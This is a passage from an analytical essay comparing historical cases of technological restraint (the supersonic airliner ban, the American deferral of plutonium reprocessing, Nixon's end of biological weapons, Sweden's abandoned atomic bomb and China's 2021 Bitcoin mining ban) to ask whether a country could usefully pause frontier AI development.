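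The FAA announced its first proposal for the new rules on 30 June 2026, almost seven months after the order's 180-day deadline. The proposal would regulate the strength of the boom at ground level instead of the aircraft's speed (Werner, 2026, *FAA Wants To Legalize Supersonic Flight If Sonic Booms Stay Quiet Enough*). A second rule will limit noise during take-off, landing and supersonic cruise. The FAA's *Supersonic Flight* gives mid-2027 as the target for completing both rules. The ban remains in force until then, and companies that want to sell a supersonic airliner do not yet know exactly how quiet it must be.

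The new aircraft are also at an early stage. The American company Boom Supersonic flew a small test aircraft, the XB-1, faster than sound in January 2025, but has not yet flown the airliner it plans to sell. NASA is testing the X-59, a research aircraft whose long, thin shape keeps the shock waves from merging, so that people on the ground should hear a soft thump. The FAA also describes Mach cutoff, a technique in which the pilot flies at a speed and altitude where the atmosphere bends the boom upward before it reaches the ground. This works only at speeds slightly above that of sound, so passengers would save much less time than they would have on the 2707.

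The planned repeal differs from the nuclear reversals in Europe, where leaders such as Merz regret the original decision. The FAA still proposes to protect people from loud booms, and most of the case for lifting the ban is that new aircraft can avoid making them. If the engineers are right, the United States can have fast airliners without the harm that led it to forbid them, but otherwise the 2707 would be nearly as hard to fly over land under the new rules as under the ban.

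## The American decision to forgo plutonium reprocessing

The United States gave up commercial plutonium reprocessing partly in the hope that other countries would follow. Congress had not expected Britain, France or the Soviet Union to follow when it cancelled the American supersonic airliner a few years earlier. In 1976 President Gerald Ford put off commercial reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, because countries can also use plutonium to make bombs. President Jimmy Carter made the delay indefinite in 1977. America's main allies continued reprocessing, and people still disagree about whether the American example did any good. The answer bears on whether a country leading in AI could slow its development elsewhere by stopping first.

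### What reprocessing does

Most power reactors run on uranium-235, which makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Inside a reactor, some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, which can also be used as fuel. Spent fuel is about 95% uranium, 1% plutonium and 4% highly radioactive waste, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Considerations for Reprocessing of Spent Nuclear Fuel* (2025).

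A reprocessing plant dissolves the spent fuel in nitric acid, separates the uranium and plutonium with solvents, and turns each into a powder. Ordinary reactors can burn a mixture of the two, but the industry's larger hope was the breeder reactor, which makes more plutonium from uranium-238 than it consumes. The arms control expert Keeny writes in *Plutonium Reprocessing Twenty Years Experience (1977-1997)* that breeders could, in principle, get up to 100 times as much energy from the same uranium.

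Reprocessing seemed essential because planners expected the United States to have up to 1,000 reactors by 2000 and thought uranium was scarce. Utilities built early reactors with small storage pools because they expected to send the spent fuel away. After the 1973 oil embargo, the price of uranium jumped from $8 to $40 a pound, which seemed to confirm that it was scarce.

### Why separated plutonium is dangerous

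Spent fuel is so radioactive that extracting its plutonium requires heavy shielding and a chemical plant. Reprocessing separates the plutonium, which makes it much easier to steal or divert. A government could also prepare every other part of a bomb in advance, then take plutonium from its civilian stockpile and finish the weapon before other countries could react.

International inspectors try to prevent plutonium from being diverted to weapons by measuring how much enters and leaves a plant. But the nuclear engineer Rossin acknowledges in *U.S. Policy on Spent Fuel Reprocessing* that the measurement error in a large plant amounts to many kilograms a month, enough for several bombs a year.

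Rossin, a former president of the American Nuclear Society, still thinks Carter's advisers exaggerated the danger. Fuel that has spent years in a power reactor contains a lot of plutonium-240, which releases neutrons that can start the chain reaction too early and make the size of the explosion unpredictable. It also gives off more heat and radiation, so an advanced country that wanted an arsenal would choose an easier route. But the United States exploded a device made from such plutonium in 1962, and Rossin concedes that a desperate government or a terrorist group might settle for an unreliable bomb. His objection therefore applies better to West Germany or Japan than to the countries that worried Washington most.

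### The decisions of Ford and Carter

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, using plutonium from its civilian programme. The United States then put pressure on proposed French and German deals to supply reprocessing or enrichment plants to Pakistan, South Korea, Taiwan and Brazil. It also banned its own exports of reprocessing technology. In April 1975 the main nuclear suppliers met in London to agree on stricter rules.

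On 28 October 1976, five days before the presidential election, President Ford said in his *Statement on Nuclear Policy* that preventing the spread of nuclear weapons "must take precedence over economic interests". He delayed commercial reprocessing in the United States and asked all countries to stop exporting reprocessing and enrichment technology for at least three years.

He said that "no single nation" could control the spread of reprocessing, and the United States now supplied less than half of the world's reactor exports. He therefore offered a reliable supply of uranium fuel to countries that gave up reprocessing and enrichment, and said the United States would negotiate with them over what to do with the spent fuel.

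Ford gave up little in the short term. A memo to him, which the State Department later published, called reprocessing "useful but not crucial" for at least the next 10 to 20 years. The country's one large commercial plant, under construction in Barnwell, South Carolina, could not have opened soon. Frontline's *Presidential Actions* notes that public hearings on the environmental effects could easily have taken two years, and that the government had not yet designed its part of the plant, which would prepare the waste for disposal.

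Carter had promised during the campaign to stop Barnwell. According to Martinez (2002), in *The Carter Administration and the Evolution of American Nuclear Nonproliferation Policy*, the promise appealed to environmentalists and still let him tell the industry that he supported nuclear power. Once he was in office, a Ford Foundation study chaired by Keeny also supported his position, finding no compelling reason to use plutonium as fuel before the end of the century.

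On 7 April 1977, President Carter deferred commercial reprocessing indefinitely and refused federal money for the Barnwell plant (Carter 1977, *Nuclear Power Policy Statement on Decisions Reached Following a Review*). He also delayed the breeder reactor programme, which Ford had left alone. He promised to enrich more uranium so that American and foreign utilities would have fuel without plutonium, and proposed an international study of safer alternatives.

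### The end of Barnwell and Clinch River

Commercial reprocessing was in trouble before either president acted. A plant at West Valley, New York, closed for upgrades in 1972 and never reopened because it could not meet stricter safety rules. General Electric gave up on another in Illinois the same year. Barnwell, which Allied-General Nuclear Services had been building since 1970, was the industry's best remaining chance.

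Carter's statement did not make reprocessing illegal. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Fuel Reprocessing* (2008), his later veto blocked a bill that would have authorised a breeder reactor and a reprocessing plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also ended most licensing proceedings for plutonium fuel. Utilities now had nowhere to send their spent fuel, so the government announced in 1977 that it would take the fuel from them, as *An Evaluation of Federal Support of the Barnwell Reprocessing Plant* (1978) describes.

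Ronald Reagan ended the deferral on 8 October 1981. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Reagan expected to lift nuclear-recycling curb* (1981), a leaked draft of his policy had promised that the government would buy the plutonium for its breeder programme, which would have made reprocessing profitable. In the final statement, Reagan (1981) asked the private sector to take the lead and ordered only a study of whether the government could buy plutonium economically. A week later Allied, one of the companies behind Barnwell, wrote to the energy secretary that it had concluded reprocessing was commercially impracticable and that the project could not go ahead on private money alone.

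The Clinch River project, a demonstration breeder reactor in Tennessee, lasted a little longer because the government was paying for most of it. Congress ended the funding in 1983, and the plutonium industry lost the customer it had counted on most.

Companies did not resume reprocessing when Reagan allowed it, so Carter's policy cannot be the only reason the United States went so long without it. Rossin argues that the policy itself drove companies away, because years of uncertainty had deterred investors. The uncertainty probably made Allied more cautious, but a profitable plant would have attracted some investor in the decades that followed.

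### Whether other countries followed

More than thirty countries took part in Carter's International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, which ran from 1977 to 1980. The American delegates tried to persuade the others that reprocessing made no economic sense. Keeny, who supported Carter's policy but thinks the United States moved too quickly, writes that France, Britain, West Germany and Japan "vehemently rejected" giving up reprocessing. The study filled nine volumes but found no new fuel cycle that would remove the danger.

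France and Britain went on to reprocess fuel for foreign customers as well as their own reactors. Japan sent fuel to both countries while developing its own plants. West Germany planned a large plant at Wackersdorf in Bavaria but abandoned it in 1989, when its utilities found it cheaper to use French and British plants. Britain stopped reprocessing in 2022. The West German and British exits came too long after Carter's decision for his example to explain them.

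America's allies had more to lose from giving up reprocessing than the United States did. The United States had large reserves of coal, oil and gas, while Japan had little fuel of its own and remembered the blockade of the Second World War. Rossin reports that some European leaders suspected the Americans of trying to win back their lead in the nuclear market. Stopping first is a poor way to persuade other countries to stop if they would have to give up more.

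The United States also put little pressure on its allies. A 1978 law required countries to get American consent before reprocessing American-supplied fuel, but Carter let nuclear trade with Western Europe continue under an existing agreement that lacked this condition.

Carter may not have expected the allies to close their plants. According to *America moves to limit nuclear fuel*, a newspaper report of his announcement, he said he had no desire to stop countries such as France and Germany from using their existing plants, but he wanted them not to sell such plants to others. Rossin and Frontline describe a more ambitious policy, meant to turn the whole world away from reprocessing. The policy clearly failed by that standard, but it did better at limiting the spread of reprocessing to new countries.

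South Korea and Taiwan, the best examples of states that the United States dissuaded from reprocessing, agreed to stop while the United States still officially planned to reprocess. Ford welcomed their decisions in October 1976, in the same speech in which he announced the delay at home. They therefore cannot have been following the American example, and their dependence on American military protection is a likelier explanation. France withdrew from its contract with Pakistan in 1978, also under American pressure. Pakistan later made its first bombs from enriched uranium, which supports Rossin's complaint that the policy closed only one of several routes to a weapon.

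The American example may still have made American pressure more effective. American diplomats would have found it harder to tell South Korea that reprocessing was unnecessary if the Barnwell plant had been running. The Ford Foundation study similarly predicted that an American decision to reprocess would increase interest in plutonium elsewhere. After 1977 a government that wanted plutonium for bombs could no longer say that every modern nuclear industry needed it, because the largest one was operating without it.

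Some evidence supports this view. Ford counted more than 30 countries that had nuclear power plants or planned to build them, but a list cited by the Congressional Research Service includes only five with commercial reprocessing facilities: France, Russia, Japan, Britain and India. Of these, only Japan has no nuclear weapons. But reprocessing was also a bad investment for most countries, so they might have avoided it whatever the United States did.

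### How cheap uranium helped

Reprocessing saves money only if fresh uranium costs more than recovering plutonium from old fuel. By about 1997 uranium cost around $12 a pound, which Keeny puts at less than a tenth of its 1977 price, adjusted for inflation. The uranium shortage that was supposed to make plutonium indispensable had not come. Demand had fallen far short of the forecasts, and American utilities had not ordered a new reactor in twenty years.

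Rossin replies that utilities cared less about fuel prices than about having breeder reactors for the distant future and a way to deal with their waste. Most studies in the 1970s found that recycled fuel would cost about the same as fresh fuel or slightly less, and fuel was only a quarter of the cost of generating nuclear power. His point about waste has some force, since about 91,000 tonnes of spent fuel is still stored at American power plants, with no permanent disposal site. But reprocessing leaves highly radioactive waste of its own, so the country would have needed a burial site in any case.

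With hindsight, the United States gave up almost nothing, because the countries that kept working on breeders gained little from them. France's Superphénix, a commercial-scale demonstration, had long technical shutdowns and ended up as a research reactor, and Japan's programme had accidents.

Ford and Carter could not be sure that plutonium would lose its appeal. Uranium was expensive when they decided, and many experts thought that breeder reactors were the future. They accepted some risk to the country's energy supply for the sake of security, though their advisers had told them that the risk was small for the next decade or two. The decision lasted because plutonium became less attractive every year. A government that paused frontier AI could not count on the same happening with AI. If the technology kept getting more useful, the pressure to resume would grow.

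### The return to reprocessing

Official policy changed several times after Reagan, but no commercial plant opened. Bill Clinton discouraged civilian use of plutonium in 1993. George W. Bush proposed an international partnership in 2006 that would have revived reprocessing, and Barack Obama stopped work on the American part in 2009. In July 2021 the nuclear regulator gave up writing new rules for reprocessing plants because it expected no applications for 10 to 20 years. Seventeen months later, a start-up called Oklo told the regulator that it was preparing an application. In *Tribute to Jimmy Carter*, the campaigner Clements (2024) still considered the financial and technical obstacles insurmountable.

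Donald Trump's second administration has gone further than its predecessors. In May 2025 Trump ordered officials to develop a policy on reprocessing and to offer surplus weapons plutonium to companies as reactor fuel. In July 2026 the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses Contenders Announced* (2026) named five states as possible hosts for sites that would combine several stages of the nuclear industry. The sites could include reprocessing, according to a Washington Post opinion piece excerpted in nuclear-news' *U.S. nuclear campuses could power a renaissance. Except for one problem* (2026). Patel's *DOE Advances Utah, Tennessee, and Oklahoma to Host-Agreement Talks* (2026) reports that in early December the department chose those three states to begin drafting host agreements. The department had also offered up to $50 million for eight projects on fuels made from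 plutonium and other elements heavier than uranium (World Nuclear News' *Next-generation fuel projects get US federal funding* (2026)).

The plan for the weapons plutonium may move faster. By June, the Department of Energy (2026) was in advanced negotiations with companies that want to turn it into fuel. The plan covers 19.7 tonnes, according to *Public Interest Groups Warn National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) on Plutonium Giveaway* (2026) by the South Carolina Environmental Law Project, which is demanding a public review. The government separated this plutonium decades ago, so using it would not require reprocessing. But private American companies have never received weapons-grade plutonium before, and experts in Kovac's *Trump plan to give start-ups plutonium harvested from Cold War–era nuclear weapons* (2026) call the idea risky.

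Supporters of the plan point to a different fuel shortage from the one people feared in the 1970s. Russia controls roughly half of the world's capacity for uranium conversion, a step between mining and enrichment (nuclear-news, *Nuclear Startups Are in “Advanced Negotiations” to Buy Cold War Plutonium*, 2026). Having uranium to mine therefore does not guarantee fuel for American reactors.

The Congressional Research Service warns that a return to reprocessing might undermine the long American effort to discourage it in states without nuclear weapons. The United States has already softened its position towards South Korea, one of the first countries it dissuaded from reprocessing. In November 2025 it said it would support a process leading to civilian enrichment and reprocessing there.

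## American biological weapons and the Swedish atomic bomb

Ford and Carter gave up a civilian technology because other countries might use it to make weapons. A few years earlier, in 1969, President Richard Nixon had ended the American biological weapons programme, and Sweden had abandoned its plans for an atomic bomb at about the same time. Both governments had to consider what the Soviet Union might do. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly built up the largest biological weapons programme any country has had.

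### The review of 1969

Biological weapons spread disease among people, animals or crops. By 1969 the United States had stocks for killing people, making them ill and ruining harvests. Living agents decay, so the armed forces had to keep replacing them, and one crop disease alone cost $800,000 a year. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* describes the programme as having just "reached fruition after 25 years of effort", so the programme Nixon ended was not a failure.

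Public criticism of such weapons had grown during the Vietnam War, according to Wampler's *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (2001). On 30 April 1969 the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, warned Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, to expect more criticism and asked for a review. Kissinger ordered one in May. The Pentagon was late with its part, so he had to extend the deadline to October, according to summaries in the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*.

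The staff of the National Security Council summarised the choices for a meeting at the end of October:

| Option | Staff's view | Who wanted it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all biological weapons | Unacceptable political cost, very doubtful military value | Possibly the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Keep only those that make people ill | High political cost, perhaps useful in a first strike on a poorly equipped enemy | Possibly the Joint Chiefs |
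| Keep only research, for attack and defence | High political cost, doubtful value | Possibly the Joint Chiefs |
| Keep only research for defence | Enough to meet the threat | All the other agencies |

The Joint Chiefs, who head the armed services, were therefore almost alone. Laird's own office recommended the last option, so the civilians in charge of the weapons favoured giving them up. In most of the other cases, the industry's owners or its ministry resisted.

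Nixon announced his decision on 25 November 1969. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) renounced all biological warfare and limited American work to defensive research, such as immunisation. It still allowed research into offensive uses where scientists needed it to work out a defence. The armed forces destroyed their stocks in 1971 and 1972.

The CIA kept a small collection of biological agents and toxins against Nixon's orders, and a Senate investigation exposed this in 1975. The exit has otherwise lasted, and according to NTI's *United States Biological Overview*, the country has had no offensive programme since 1969.

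### Why Nixon gave the weapons up

The council's staff wrote that lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility". The weapons' effects were hard to predict and confine. People take days to fall ill, so a country might not notice an attack at first, and retaliation in kind would come too late to achieve anything. In an all-out war with the Soviet Union, nuclear weapons would already have done the damage. Nuclear weapons could also deter a biological attack, which made them a substitute for American biological weapons.

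Nixon treated chemical weapons differently. The United States had about 30,000 tons of chemical agents, and he renounced their first use but kept a stock to deter or retaliate against a chemical attack. His advisers could at least describe a use for them on a European battlefield, where they thought Soviet forces were better prepared. Most of his advisers thought the biological weapons he renounced in the same memorandum were useless, so giving them up is fairly weak evidence that a great power will give up a weapon it values.

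Another argument for giving up biological weapons was that they were too cheap. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, had come across them in 1963 during a summer job at the government's arms control agency. In Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, he recalls asking an officer at Fort Detrick, the army's research centre in Maryland, why the country made them. The officer said they would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson thought this was an excellent reason to stop, because the United States benefited from keeping weapons of mass destruction so expensive that hardly anyone else could afford them.

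Meselson made a similar case to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on the day that Laird asked for the review. In his testimony, which appeared in *Behind the Nixon Policy for Chemical and Biological Warfare*, he said that biological weapons might attract poor or small countries without nuclear weapons, but were "useless and foolish" as a strategic threat between nuclear powers. An attack would leave the victim's missiles intact and ready to fire back.

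It is harder to tell how much this argument mattered to Nixon. A paper published by the State Department shows that officials in the Johnson administration had already assumed that the spread of such weapons to new states was against American interests. The argument hardly appears in the staff summary of October 1969, apart from a remark that almost any industrial country could make biological agents. But Meselson told Rezek, an editor at the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that it was one of the two main reasons in the full memorandum for Nixon. The other was that the United States already had more reliable weapons.

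Meselson had unusual access to Kissinger. They had eaten lunch in the same Harvard building for years, and when they ran into each other at Boston airport after the 1968 election, Kissinger asked what he should do about "your thing". Meselson offered to write him some papers. But Nixon's science advisers also recommended ending the programme, and nearly every agency agreed, so Nixon would probably have made the same decision without Meselson.

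Meselson may have had more effect on toxins, the poisons that living things produce, which the November decision had not clearly covered. Kissinger proposed banning toxins made by organisms but allowing the same substances if chemists made them. In his paper, Meselson borrowed a line from a newspaper editorial questioning how the president could renounce nerve gas "only to accept botulism", though Nixon had renounced only the first use of nerve gas. In February 1970 Nixon banned toxins however they were made. Meselson says Kissinger later told him that the paper's passage on the president's credibility was the only part that mattered. This account relies on Meselson's memory of a conversation, but it fits what else is known about Nixon's motives. The day after the November announcement, Nixon had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Lyndon Johnson could never have achieved such a thing.

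### The treaty and the Soviet programme

Britain, which had also given up its biological weapons, proposed a treaty to ban them everywhere. The Soviet Union opposed this until 1971, then negotiated the final wording with the United States. Countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975. It bans states from developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or transferring biological weapons.

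The convention has no inspections. Historians disagree about whether the British draft provided for them; *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) says it did. A country that suspects a breach can complain to the United Nations Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. Countries therefore had to rely on spies for verification, which means checking that another country is keeping to an agreed limit.

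At the end of 1971, a few months before the Biological Weapons Convention was signed, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of a programme that had begun in 1928. The new work relied on genetic engineering, which had not been available to the Americans. It used 40 to 50 facilities, many of them under Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug maker. The convention made the whole programme illegal from 1975.

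Nobody outside the Soviet Union knows exactly why its leaders did this. Zilinskas (2016) explains in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that the government records are still classified, and that most of the people who talked were scientists too junior to have seen the decision made. He suggests that one cause was the poor state of Soviet biology. Biologists who wanted money for genetic engineering could get it by telling the military what the new methods might do.

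Western governments knew little about the Soviet programme. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, summarising a book by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, says American intelligence on it in the 1970s was "meager and often of dubious value". An accidental release of anthrax in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979 aroused suspicion, but Soviet officials blamed the outbreak on infected meat.

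Defectors revealed the secret programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, director of one of Biopreparat's main institutes, reached Britain in October 1989 and described his work there. Britain and the United States protested in March 1990, then raised the matter with Soviet leaders as many as fifteen times by July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev denied that the programme existed, although Leitenberg finds clear proof in Soviet documents that he knew about it. According to the History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010), Soviet officials had discussed how to respond and decided to keep hiding it.

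Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted the programme in 1992 and promised to end it. Later that year Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, became the second senior official to defect to the West (CISSM (2019)). Russia agreed in September 1992 to let foreigners visit its military laboratories, but talks on how to arrange the visits dragged on until they stopped in 1996. The three main military sites were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote in 2014, and Russian officials had gone back to denying that the Soviet Union ever had an offensive programme.

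### Whether Nixon made a mistake

The American exit from biological weapons did not bring about a Soviet one. The Soviet Union broke the convention for more than fourteen years before other countries had a witness from inside the programme.

The damage to American security was much smaller than this suggests. Leitenberg found no evidence that the Soviet Union could deliver biological weapons to the American mainland outside Alaska, so the likely targets were Europe and China. An American biological arsenal would have done little to protect either. The United States would still have relied on nuclear weapons to deter a Soviet attack, as Nixon's advisers had assumed. Their argument did not depend on their mistaken belief that the Soviet programme was far less dangerous than it was.

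Nixon's decision probably didn't cause the Soviet expansion either. The Soviet programme was forty years old by then and had continued whether or not the United States had one. An American programme might even have helped the Soviet one. Leitenberg writes that nearly every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed something visible in American work before 1969, some of which the Pentagon had carelessly published.

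American agencies gave Soviet leaders reason to doubt that the United States had given up its offensive biological weapons programme. Since 1965 the FBI and the army had been feeding Soviet intelligence false information through a double agent, and after November 1969 they used him to suggest that the programme continued in secret. The White House found out only in 1971, and the messages ended by the middle of that year. The book's summary suggests that the deception may have strengthened an existing Soviet belief that the Americans were cheating, though Leitenberg later concluded from interviews that it had not affected the Soviet decision. Soviet officials could not have checked whether the Americans had stopped, and those who suspected cheating were partly right, because the CIA had kept a hidden stock.

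Nixon probably could not have traded the weapons for inspections, though a critic could argue that he should have done that instead of giving them up for nothing. The Soviet Union then refused almost any foreign inspection on its territory, and weapons that American officials called useless would not have been worth much in a trade. The United States has not always wanted inspections either. In 2001 George W. Bush's administration rejected a protocol for checking compliance, saying it doubted that the checks would work and worried about biodefence research and commercial secrets.

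Meselson believes the threat from biological weapons would be much greater today if the United States had kept its programme, because no effort to stop other countries from acquiring them would have been credible. He is defending his own life's work, and nobody can test the claim, but it is at least plausible, since very few countries have acquired these weapons even though many could.

The renunciation was therefore a good decision for a country that had other ways to protect itself. The mistake was to treat the convention as if it had solved the problem. A government that paused frontier AI alone would have to ask what would protect it if a rival continued in secret for fourteen years. The United States in 1969 could answer that question far more easily than most governments could.

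### Sweden's plans for a bomb

Sweden had no nuclear arsenal to fall back on and belonged to no alliance. It had stayed out of the Second World War, and afterwards its armed forces had to plan for a Soviet invasion across the Baltic without any promise of help. Soon after the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945, the Supreme Commander asked the new defence research institute (FOA) to find out what it could about the atomic bomb. In 1948 FOA's scientists estimated that Sweden could build one in about eight years.

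The civilian nuclear programme was to provide the material for the bomb. In 1947 the government set up a company, AB Atomenergi, which planned reactors that would run on natural uranium and produce plutonium. Sweden could mine the uranium itself, so it would not need fuel from a foreign government that might forbid its use in weapons.

Sweden's Supreme Commander, Nils Swedlund, publicly called for nuclear weapons in 1954. Military planners wanted about a hundred fairly small ones to use against an invasion fleet and the ports it sailed from. They hoped the prospect of heavy losses would deter the Soviet Union from invading, though they did not expect to match its strength.

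Other countries took the plans seriously. According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, in February 1963 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, named Sweden as one of eight countries that might acquire nuclear weapons within ten years. Sweden had capable physicists and engineers, its own uranium and years of research on how a bomb would work.

Sweden never had enough plutonium. Its first power reactor, at Ågesta outside Stockholm, started only in 1963. A larger one at Marviken, which could also have supplied a weapons programme, never went into operation, and Sweden never built a full-scale reprocessing plant. It was probably some years from a usable weapon when it stopped, although it could have been much closer if its politicians had agreed to build one in the 1950s.

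### Why Sweden stopped

The Social Democrats, who led the government throughout these years, could not agree on whether Sweden should build a bomb. Tage Erlander, the prime minister, at first leaned towards building one. His foreign minister, Östen Undén, opposed it, as did the party's women's federation from 1956. The opposition Conservatives wanted the weapon, so a Social Democratic split could have weakened Erlander considerably.

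Erlander dealt with this by not deciding. In 1958 the government refused to fund research on building a bomb but funded research on protection against one. The next year a party committee, with the young Olof Palme as its secretary, recommended putting off the choice and keeping Sweden's "freedom of action". The line between the two kinds of research was blurred, because scientists who study the effects of a bomb also learn how to make one, and FOA used the protection budget to keep open the option of building one. Nixon's memorandum later left the line between defensive and offensive research similarly unclear.

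The delay mattered because the case for the bomb weakened in the meantime. In the mid-1950s many officers saw nuclear weapons as a cheap way to add firepower. As the cost estimates became more realistic, the services realized they would have to pay for the bomb from their own budgets. The air force was planning an expensive new combat aircraft, the Viggen, and the army and navy had plans of their own. By the mid-1960s the military leadership had stopped pressing for a bomb. Public opinion had also turned against it, after a campaign that began in the late 1950s.

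Although Sweden was officially neutral, it also expected help from the United States. A government commission confirmed in 1994 that Swedish officers had secretly prepared to cooperate with NATO countries in a war. In 1960 the American government made it policy to be ready to help Sweden against a Soviet attack and to discourage it from building an atomic bomb. Many Swedish planners came to believe that the Soviet Union could not invade without risking a wider war, in which it would face American nuclear weapons. No treaty guaranteed American help, so Sweden was relying on its judgment of American interests.

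The United States also made Sweden's civilian nuclear programme less useful for weapons by offering enriched uranium at an attractive price, on condition that buyers used it peacefully. Swedish utilities switched to reactors that needed enriched uranium, including those covered by the 1980 referendum. Sweden then no longer had a commercial reason to pursue its independent route using natural uranium.

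Sweden's government had already said that a bomb was not in the country's interest when it signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in August 1968, so the treaty did not cause the exit. It did make the exit easier to justify and harder to undo. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted international inspections, so Sweden could expect the same restraint from neighbours such as West Germany. Swedish diplomats had also campaigned for disarmament since the early 1960s and would have looked foolish with a bomb programme at home. FOA ended the remaining work by 1972.

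Sweden gave up more than Nixon did, because a bomb might have strengthened its defences and it had no substitute of its own. But it had not yet built the bomb, and it thought American weapons would provide much of the same protection. It has never restarted the programme, and in 2024 it joined NATO, which made that American protection a formal commitment.

### How many countries gave up the bomb

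In 1960 Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote that no country had yet "resisted the temptation" to make atomic weapons once it was able to. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the capability by the 1970s. Today nine countries have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

Many more countries considered or started a programme, though estimates of the number differ. Maas's survey covers 31 to 38 programmes. If nine of them belong to today's nuclear powers, the other 22 to 29, or roughly three quarters, ended without leaving their country a bomb. According to Asterisk, a dozen countries seriously considered or pursued nuclear weapons from the 1950s onwards, including Sweden, Canada and Australia.

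Much of the difference comes from what people count as a programme. Some lists include any government that asked its scientists for a study. Others include only governments that made a political decision to build, which could exclude even Sweden, since its parliament never made one. The broad lists make restraint look common partly because they include countries that gave up very little.

Nuclear programmes have also ended in different ways. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and United Nations inspectors destroyed what remained of Iraq's programme after the Gulf War of 1991. Those programmes ended by force, so they are not deliberate exits. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up weapons that the Soviet Union had left on their territory, in return for economic help and security assurances, but they had never built or fully controlled those weapons. South Africa is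 the only country that built its own bombs, six in all, and then dismantled them.

Even with these problems, nuclear weapons are better evidence about restraint than most technologies. People who collect cases of abandoned technologies usually start from the exits, and so cannot tell what distinguishes them from the times when a government went ahead. With the bomb, historians know a good deal about both. McNamara's list is especially useful because he drew it up before anyone knew how most of the cases would turn out:

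| Country | Outcome | American protection in the 1960s |
|---|---|---|
| China | Built the bomb | No |
| Israel | Built the bomb | No formal guarantee |
| India | Built the bomb | No |
| South Africa | Built the bomb, later dismantled it | No |
| West Germany | Did not build it | Formal alliance |
| Japan | Did not build it | Formal alliance |
| Australia | Did not build it | Formal alliance |
| Sweden | Did not build it | Expected, but not promised |

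Only four of the eight countries refrained from building a bomb, a lower share than the broad count suggests. They were exactly the four that could expect American protection. Eight cases cannot prove that protection was the reason, and Britain and France, which already had programmes and were not on the list, built nuclear weapons as members of NATO. The United States also pressured the allies it protected, so it is hard to tell whether they refrained because they felt protected or because they feared losing that protection.

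## China's ban on Bitcoin mining

China took about four months in 2021 to ban Bitcoin mining, an industry in which it led the world, while Sweden took more than a decade to decide against an atomic bomb. Mining is physically more like AI than a bomb or an airliner is, because it also uses large buildings full of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Most of China's miners shut down or left, but some carried on in secret, and mining worldwide soon recovered.

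### How mining works, and why so much of it was in China

Bitcoin is a digital currency with no central bank. Computers around the world keep a shared record of payments, and miners compete to add the next batch of payments by guessing numbers until one satisfies a mathematical rule. The winner receives new bitcoins. Miners use chips that can only be used for mining, and they look for the cheapest electricity. Mining is usually measured by the hashrate, the number of guesses per second. One exahash per second (EH/s) is a billion billion guesses per second.

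China had cheap coal power in Xinjiang and Inner Mongolia and hydropower in Sichuan, and miners moved their machines with the seasons. In 2020 Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 14.9% at the start of the rainy season to 61.1% at its peak, while Xinjiang's fell from 55.1% to 9.6%, according to Rauchs (2021), in *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus*. Because miners already moved their machines across the country every year, they could also move them abroad.

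Beijing had discouraged mining for years, but Fortune (2021) reported that authorities in some remote areas welcomed it for the revenue. Some offered tax cuts and cheap power. The University of Cambridge estimated that China had about 65% of the world's Bitcoin mining in April 2020. The energy research group EPRINC prefers a figure of 79% for the same month, so the industry's size is uncertain even for the period when mining was legal.

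### The ban of 2021

Inner Mongolia's government acted first, announcing in March 2021 that it would approve no new cryptocurrency mines and close existing ones by April because it had to meet targets for energy use (China Daily's *Inner Mongolia shutters cryptocurrency mining operations* (2021)).

On 21 May, a financial stability committee of the State Council, China's cabinet, promised to "crack down on bitcoin mining and trading behaviour". Vice-Premier Liu He chaired the committee, and this was the first time the State Council had targeted mining, according to South China Morning Post's *China to crack down on mining of cryptocurrencies*. Within days, one region that had already launched a platform for the public to report miners proposed tough penalties (Carbon Brief's *China Briefing, 27 May 2021* (2021)). Qinghai and Yunnan also imposed restrictions. In June, Sichuan listed 26 suspected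 mining projects and said it would close any it confirmed, according to China Daily's *Sichuan targets virtual currency mining* (2021).

National rules followed on 24 September, when the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, published a notice it had issued with ten other authorities. The notice banned new mining projects and required existing ones to close in an orderly way. Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021) describes two of the main tools. Power companies could no longer supply miners, and the central government would include the ban on new projects in its assessments of how well local governments were saving energy. These assessments gave local officials who had welcomed the revenue from mining a reason to turn against the miners.

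Banks had to recover their loans to miners, and local governments had to end their tax and rent benefits. Mines that were still closing paid a surcharge of at least 0.30 yuan per kilowatt-hour. Inner Mongolia charged 1 yuan and Sichuan 2 yuan, while businesses there normally paid about 0.6 to 0.8 yuan for electricity. At those prices hardly anyone could mine at a profit.

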